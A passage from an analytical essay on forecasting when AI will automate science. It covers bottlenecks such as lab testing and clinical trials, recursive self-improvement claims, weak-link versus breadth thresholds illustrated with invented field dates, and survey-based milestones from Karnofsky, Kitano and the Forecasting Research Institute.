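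GNoME, another of the team's projects, shows what can happen when the next step is slow. It predicts which combinations of atoms would form stable materials, and produced 2.2 million candidates, of which 380,000 looked stable enough to be promising. Kohli estimates that this was equivalent to 800 years of progress, but acknowledges that laboratories still have to make and test the best candidates. At the A-Lab's original pace of 58 targets in 17 days, a single laboratory would take about 300 years to try each of the 380,000 once. Materials scientists don't need to try them all, and they can build more laboratories. Still, GNoME mostly moved the bottleneck from predicting materials to making them, whereas many biologists could use AlphaFold's predictions straight away.

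### Is AI research the only field that matters?

Some people think AI research matters far more than the other fields that sciences depend on, because it produces better AI, which scientists in every field can use. If AI could do all of AI research, it could build a better successor, which could build a better one in turn. The resulting systems could then learn chemistry, design robots for ecologists and find faster ways to test drugs. On this argument, forecasters only need to predict when AI research will be automated, because the other sciences will follow.

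*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies, and that some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. Bao (鲍) reported on a Chinese financial news site in August 2026, in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*, that Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, had told an event that recursive self-improvement was the core investment thesis behind the industry's spending. Google alone is spending about $200 billion this year on data centres and related equipment. Sekhon said that AI was still far from redesigning itself unaided, but he compared the way it now helps build parts of new models to using steam engines to make the next steam engines. Senior researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI predicted at the same event that recursive self-improvement would arrive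 in 2027 or 2028.

The argument could fail at either of its two steps. AI might not speed up AI research very much, or better AI might not speed up the other sciences.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of the first step. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

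Less than two months later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve the AI's successors.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem. If each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, the index could rise at a steady rate even while AI contributes a great deal, because progress would otherwise have slowed down. Jones suggests the same about earlier inventions and economic growth. Kavukcuoglu may also have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for any help that AI gives its developers, whereas Sekhon reserved the full sense for AI that can design a new model alone. The company released several models that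 autumn, so the later account may reflect newer results.

The October account is better evidence on whether progress has sped up, because it relies on a measured trend. The finding also fits the idea of weak links. If writing code was never the slowest part of AI research, automating most of it would have a modest effect. AI agents that do the engineering well but choose poor tests would also have a modest effect. But a steady trend in October doesn't show that the trend will stay steady once AI can do the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear.

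AI research may also have weak links outside the field. Developers need chips to run their experiments, and chips come from factories that take years to build. A million AI researchers with no extra computing power could think of many more experiments than they could run. How much this would slow them depends on how well better ideas can make up for missing chips, and so again on *r*.

The second step is harder to assess, because no company has yet completed the first. A much better AI would help any scientist whose work consists largely of reading, reasoning and programming. It might also invent instruments and methods that remove the need for slow experiments, as Amodei hopes. But if AI research became fully automatic in 2028, theorists might notice the effects within weeks, while doctors might wait until the late 2030s for some trial results. Automating AI research would then be an important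 early step toward automating all the other fields, but its date could not substitute for theirs.

### Which slow fields hold others back?

A slow field matters to the rest of science if researchers in other fields would notice it publishing nothing for ten years. If people stopped developing scientific instruments, biologists, chemists and astronomers would all soon be repeating the same kinds of measurement, but chemists would hardly notice if ecologists stopped publishing.

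Areas such as electrical devices and materials processing are central in the patent network, so materials science is a good candidate for a field whose slow progress would hold others back. A better material for chips or batteries might be useful in almost any laboratory, and it could also speed up AI.

AI also depends on the fields that produce its data, even if their methods are slow. AlphaFold, for example, depended on the Protein Data Bank. If no similar archive exists for how cells change over time, developers who want AI to predict those changes will have to wait for someone to measure them, however good their models are at mathematics.

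Most other sciences depend little on clinical medicine. Drugs are on the edge of the patent network, and few physicists or chemists need the result of a stroke trial. Slow trials mainly affect patients and medical researchers, who need data from people to choose the next drug. Slow trials could therefore delay cures by many years while hardly delaying other sciences.

Slow progress in much of ecology also seems to hold back few other fields. A study of wolves in one valley may matter a great deal to conservationists, but very little other research depends on it. But climate scientists need to know how much carbon dioxide plants will absorb, so the 20-year grass experiment at Cedar Creek bears directly on their models. Epidemiologists need to know which wild animals carry viruses that could infect people.

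Even a minor input can become important once everything else is fast. Suppose that ecology makes up 1% of what climate scientists need, and that *r* is −1. If AI makes the other 99% ten times faster and leaves ecology unchanged, climate science goes about 9.2 times faster, so ecology's lag hardly matters. If AI makes the other 99% a hundred times faster, climate science goes only about 50 times faster, because ecology now takes up half the time. In the software example, unlimited progress in 2% of the economy raises output by about 2%. If that 2% instead stayed unchanged while progress in everything else was unlimited, output could rise at most 50-fold.

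Climate scientists might get around that limit by using satellites to estimate how much carbon plants absorb, instead of waiting for another field experiment. A missing result may be impossible to replace within a few months, but over ten years researchers often find another way to get it. So *r* between two fields probably rises with time, which makes permanent bottlenecks rarer than temporary ones. It rises least when the missing result is a record of slow change, such as a record of how a grassland responds to twenty years of extra carbon dioxide.

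## Setting the threshold: every field, most fields or one

Forecasters can disagree about how many fields AI must automate before science as a whole counts as automated. They could therefore give very different dates for automated science even if they agree on when AI will automate each field and how much each field holds back the others.

Suppose they all accept these invented dates for when AI will match human researchers, judged by the same standard in every field.

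| Field | Year |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2027 |
| Software | 2029 |
| Chemistry | 2034 |
| Ecology | 2045 |
| Clinical medicine | 2050 |

The date for automated science is 2027 if automating any one field is enough, 2034 if AI has to automate most fields (three of the five), and 2050 if it has to automate all five. Two forecasters who agree on when AI will automate each field can therefore give dates 23 years apart because they use different thresholds.

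The "every field" rule sets a *weakest-link threshold*, which AI reaches only when it automates the last required field or task. The "most fields" rule sets a *breadth threshold*, which AI reaches when it has automated a stated share of the fields or tasks.

Under each rule, the date depends on a single field. If medicine were delayed from 2050 to 2090, the "every field" date would be 40 years later and the other two dates would stay the same. If chemistry were delayed to 2044, only the "most fields" date would change. If two people both use the "most fields" rule, a disagreement about the speed of drug trials probably makes no difference to their forecasts.

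A breadth threshold also depends on how forecasters divide science. If they replaced clinical medicine with cardiology, oncology and neurology, each dated 2050, there would be seven fields and "most" would mean four. The date would move from 2034 to 2045 with no change in AI.

Forecasters could weight each field by its research spending, so that a tiny field doesn't count as much as a huge one. Suppose AI reaches the threshold when it has automated fields that receive at least half of all spending. Mathematics and software together receive 30%, ecology receives 5%, and chemistry and medicine split the other 65%. If medicine's share is 45% or less, the date is 2034. If it is above 45% but no more than 50%, the date is 2045, and if it is above 50%, the date is 2050. Raising medicine's share from 45% to just over 50% would therefore delay the milestone by 16 years.

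AI could change the budgets too. If it made chemistry much cheaper, funders might spend less on chemistry, and medicine's share would grow. AI's success in chemistry could then push the milestone further away. Forecasters could prevent this by fixing the shares at their 2026 values, but by 2045 those shares might be a poor measure of how much each field mattered.

### From dates to probabilities

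The choice of threshold also matters when forecasters give probabilities. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of automating each of the five fields by a certain year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of automating all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the chance of automating at least one is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. If AI automates either all five or none, both chances are 80%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. For the middle column of the table, suppose there is a 75% chance that AI progresses quickly, in which case each field has a 95% chance, and a 25% chance that it progresses slowly, in which case each field has a 35% chance. Each field's overall chance is still 80%.

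| Fields that AI automates | Independent | Partly linked | Move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99.97% | 97% | 80% |
| At least three | 94% | 81% | 80% |
| All five | 33% | 58% | 80% |

AI's test scores share a common factor, which is a reason to expect some link between fields. But the link is unlikely to be perfect, because some research has to wait for events that fast progress in AI wouldn't speed up, such as strokes in patients.

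The number of fields also matters under the "every field" rule. If forecasters divided science into 46 independent fields, each with an 80% chance of being automated, the chance of AI automating them all would be only about one in 29,000. If the fields were so closely linked that AI would automate either all of them or none, the chance would still be 80%. Anyone who uses this rule therefore needs to estimate how closely the fields are linked, as well as forecast each one.

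For the same reason, a forecaster can't find the median date for automating all fields by taking the latest of the separate medians. If AI has a 50% chance of automating medicine by 2050 and an independent 60% chance of automating ecology by then, its chance of automating both by 2050 is only 30%.

An AI agent that can do most research tasks may still fail at almost every research project. According to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (October 2025), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI studied 57 AI agents, which completed specific research tasks about 70% of the time but could generate an idea, run an experiment and write a full report only 1% of the time. A project that required 13 independent steps to succeed, each with a 70% chance, would also succeed about 1% of the time. Agents have improved since the study.

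### Which rules real milestones use

Real milestones usually combine a rule about fields with a rule about tasks. Karnofsky's 2016 definition requires AI to perform all the functions of a scientist, but for only one sufficiently important technology. PASTA is equally strict about tasks but covers science and technology in general. It includes only the activities needed to speed up science, which might leave out parts of ecology, so it isn't quite an "every field" milestone.

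*Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) is closer to the "any field" rule. Kitano wrote that the goal doesn't imply that AI will make all major discoveries, and suggested starting with the molecular mechanisms of biology. But the AI has to produce a continuous flow of discoveries, choose its own topics and explain why its results matter. Kitano uses the Nobel Prize as a symbol of quality, so an AI could meet the challenge even though only living people and organisations can currently win the prize.

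The survey in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower threshold, the ability to make a Nobel-level discovery. In August 2026, 91% of responding Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to reach it by 2030. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, the question covered only what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way.

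Even this milestone is hard to date. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, but many people would call a solution to a Millennium Prize problem a Nobel-level discovery. By that standard, AI reached the milestone with the Navier-Stokes proof in September, within weeks of the survey. Someone who counts only the sciences that have a Nobel Prize might say AI has not reached it yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a much more demanding milestone. A commercially available AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The milestone therefore has a weakest-link threshold for occupations, because every one must qualify, and a breadth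 threshold for tasks, because 90% of them are enough.

This threshold covers law and accounting as well as research but leaves out physical work, so an AI could reach it without being able to count wolves or mix chemicals.

| Milestone | Fields or occupations required | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's 2016 definition | Whatever one hugely important technology needs | Every function of a scientist |
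| PASTA | Whatever is needed to speed up science and technology | Essentially everything people do |
| Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge | One field could be enough | Whole research projects, repeatedly |
| Question from Sacher and colleagues | One field could be enough | One Nobel-level discovery |
| Forecasting Research Institute's milestone | Every mainly non-physical occupation | 90% of non-physical tasks in each |

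The institute's median expert gave 2050 as the date for its milestone, and the median superforecaster gave 2047. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Both dates are conditional on AI reaching the milestone before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely.

Without that assumption, the dates are later. Multiplying the 80% chance that AI reaches the milestone this century by the 50% chance that, if it does, it does so by 2050 gives a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' conditional estimate for 2065 was 75%, which gives a 60% chance by then. AI would therefore have an even chance of reaching the milestone by the late 2050s. This date is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

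The question is also about when most of the panel will *agree* that such AI exists, so forecasters have to predict other people's opinions as well as AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its report on earlier surveys because of an error involving a similarly framed question.

### How much of the disagreement comes from the rule

The same panel answered a question with a much lower threshold. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. That is 20 years before the experts' date for every non-physical occupation. The superforecasters' dates for the two questions were 2028 and 2047. The dates depended far more on the question than on the group, since experts and superforecasters differed by only two or three years on each.

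Some of the 20 years comes from the higher standard rather than the number of occupations, because outperforming most professionals at nearly all their tasks is harder than usually finishing a day's programming work.

Even so, the rule could explain much of the apparent disagreement between AI companies and forecasters. Someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and AI that can do every non-physical occupation in 2050 would agree with both 91% of Anthropic's responding staff and the institute's median expert.

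Sacher and colleagues' survey shows a similar effect within each group. Among the staff, 91% expected a Nobel-level discovery, but just over half expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030. Among the public, 39% of adults expected the discovery, but only 5% of workers expected AI to be able to do that much of their work.

People also disagree when the rule stays the same, because they disagree about AI itself, and a better definition would not settle that. Staff's and the public's answers to the same question about a Nobel-level discovery differed by 52 percentage points. Ross King, an organiser of the Nobel Turing Challenge, told Scientific American that AI would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, but that it might take 10 years or 50. Sam Rodriques, who leads the AI research laboratory FutureHouse, expected a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030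 at the latest".

### Why require everything

Karnofsky's argument about population growth is the best reason for a weakest-link threshold. If people still have to do 10% of the work behind each new idea, AI can make research at most ten times faster before progress depends on the number of people again. At 1%, the limit is 100 times. At zero, the number of people no longer sets a limit, and AI can keep producing ideas for better AI as long as it has enough computing power and other resources. The limit therefore disappears only when the last 1% is automated. Karnofsky thinks today's AI can't start this loop because it can't do everything the loop requires.

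The argument supports requiring automation of every *task* in the loop, which is different from requiring it in every *field*. AI could design better AI, better chips and the robots that build them without being able to study wolves. If the loop needed only mathematics, software and chemistry, the date in the invented example would be 2034 instead of 2050.

Requiring every field also means that a minor obstacle can postpone the milestone forever. If the law always requires people on the ethics committees that approve drug trials, AI will never do all the work of clinical medicine, however capable it becomes. A forecaster can avoid this by asking only what AI *could* do, but the date is then a weaker guide to when medicine will speed up.

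### Why most fields might be enough

The main argument for a breadth threshold is that one slow field should not obscure a transformation in the rest of science. In the invented example, AI would match human researchers in mathematics, software, chemistry and ecology by 2046, but would not reach the "every field" milestone until 2050. A government that waited until then to prepare for automated science would be far too late.

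The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to expect something similar for the economy. It rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's scale for comparing technologies. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at least as important as a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. By the same calculation as before, they gave it only about a 20% chance of being able to do every non-physical occupation by 2039. The comparison mixes average and median answers, but it suggests many experts think AI could transform society while some occupations still require people.

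A forecaster who sets the threshold at "most fields" still has to choose what share counts as most. With the invented dates, requiring three fields out of five gives 2034 and requiring four gives 2045, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either. The fields not yet automated could also be ones that many others depend on, such as the development of scientific instruments.

### Why one field might be enough

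An argument by Adam Mastroianni, a psychologist who writes the blog Experimental History, could support the "any field" rule. He distinguishes weak-link problems, where the result depends on the worst parts, from strong-link problems, where it depends on the best. Food safety is a weak-link problem because one contaminated meal can kill you. Music is a strong-link problem because you can listen to the songs you love and ignore the rest.

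Mastroianni thinks science is a strong-link problem. Scientists once believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning supposedly released, and in an invisible ether that carried light. These theories did little lasting harm, because better ones replaced them. He concludes that journals and funders do more damage by blocking unusual ideas than they prevent by blocking bad ones.

His argument fits AI's work in mathematics well. OpenAI's model failed on most of the problems it tried for the October release, but those failures matter very little compared with the hundreds it solved. If only the best results count, a forecaster should look at AI's best discovery instead of its average performance.

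But Mastroianni was writing about good and bad research, and doesn't claim that one field can make up for another. Even with the best theorem ever proved, a doctor still wouldn't know whether a new drug prevents strokes. So his argument is a better reason to judge each field by its best results than to judge all of science by its best field.

Even within a field, the best results may not be enough. One of Mastroianni's readers replied that science also has "average level problems", since people use it to answer many small practical questions. The reader described a doctor who complains that hundreds of papers on some very common drugs still leave large uncertainties. A brilliant discovery about a different drug would not help that doctor's patients. Mastroianni also warns against treating a weak-link problem as a strong-link one.

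### A separate date for each field

Forecasters could publish a profile, a list of dates or probabilities for each field, instead of combining the fields into a single date. Someone planning a programming course could use the software date, and a hospital could use the one for clinical medicine. Readers who wanted a single date could still combine the fields by whichever rule suited their purpose.

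A profile also lets forecasters find their mistakes earlier. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only 5 correct answers out of 15, but it showed that the forecast for software was too low. A forecast for all of science might not have been tested in this way for decades.

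Specialists can also choose a suitable test for their own field. The former theoretical physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to complete an extremely long calculation in his old subfield, and Claude did it about a month later. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, a guest post for Anthropic, von Hippel (2026) explains that he wanted a problem he knew was hard because he had tried something similar. He also preferred a calculation to a problem that needed a new idea, since nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody finds it.

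His test lasted only a month, so a profile would need frequent updates. It would also be long, and five separate probabilities don't tell readers how likely AI is to automate all five fields. In the earlier example, that chance could be from 33% to 80%, depending on how closely the fields were linked. Forecasters would also have to publish an estimate of those links, and few readers would find it easy to use. Readers who wanted to know when science as a whole would speed up would still have to combine the dates themselves.

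### A milestone defined by effects

Another alternative is to forecast AI's effects rather than its capabilities. A forecaster might ask when AI will double the number of effective new drugs that reach patients each year, or when it will raise economic growth above 10%. Judging whether these milestones had been reached wouldn't require deciding whether AI had automated a particular field, such as ecology.

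Milestones based on effects can give quite different results from milestones based on ability. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, because people disagreed about what would happen if AI could automate AI research. Some expected the resulting acceleration to transform the economy, while others doubted the effects would be so dramatic.

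Polling in 2026 also suggests that many people may have become more optimistic about AI's scientific discoveries without expecting much more economic growth. The pollster Morning Consult repeated Sacher and colleagues' questions in September, shortly after AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem. The share of US adults who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change in the survey. But when Anthropic put people's answers into its economic model, the median forecast for growth in 2030 rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%. The survey can't show whether the Navier-Stokes result caused the increased optimism about discoveries.

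The main drawback of an effects-based milestone is delay. If AI became able to design excellent stroke drugs in 2030, and each took 11 years to reach patients, the effect would not appear until 2041. In a footnote, Muehlhauser avoids this delay by counting an impact as having arrived once it is more or less locked in, even if most of it comes later. He says that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been guaranteed by about 1810. This method gives an earlier date, but nobody could have confirmed that date in 1810.

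Forecasters would also have to show that AI caused the change. Drug approvals might double because governments simplified the rules for trials, and economic growth might rise for reasons unrelated to science.

Choosing an effect to measure also brings back the problem of how to weight the fields. A milestone based on economic growth gives a lot of weight to chemistry and software, which produce things people buy, and almost none to work on the Riemann hypothesis. One based on years of healthy life mostly measures medicine, so its date would depend largely on how long clinical trials take.
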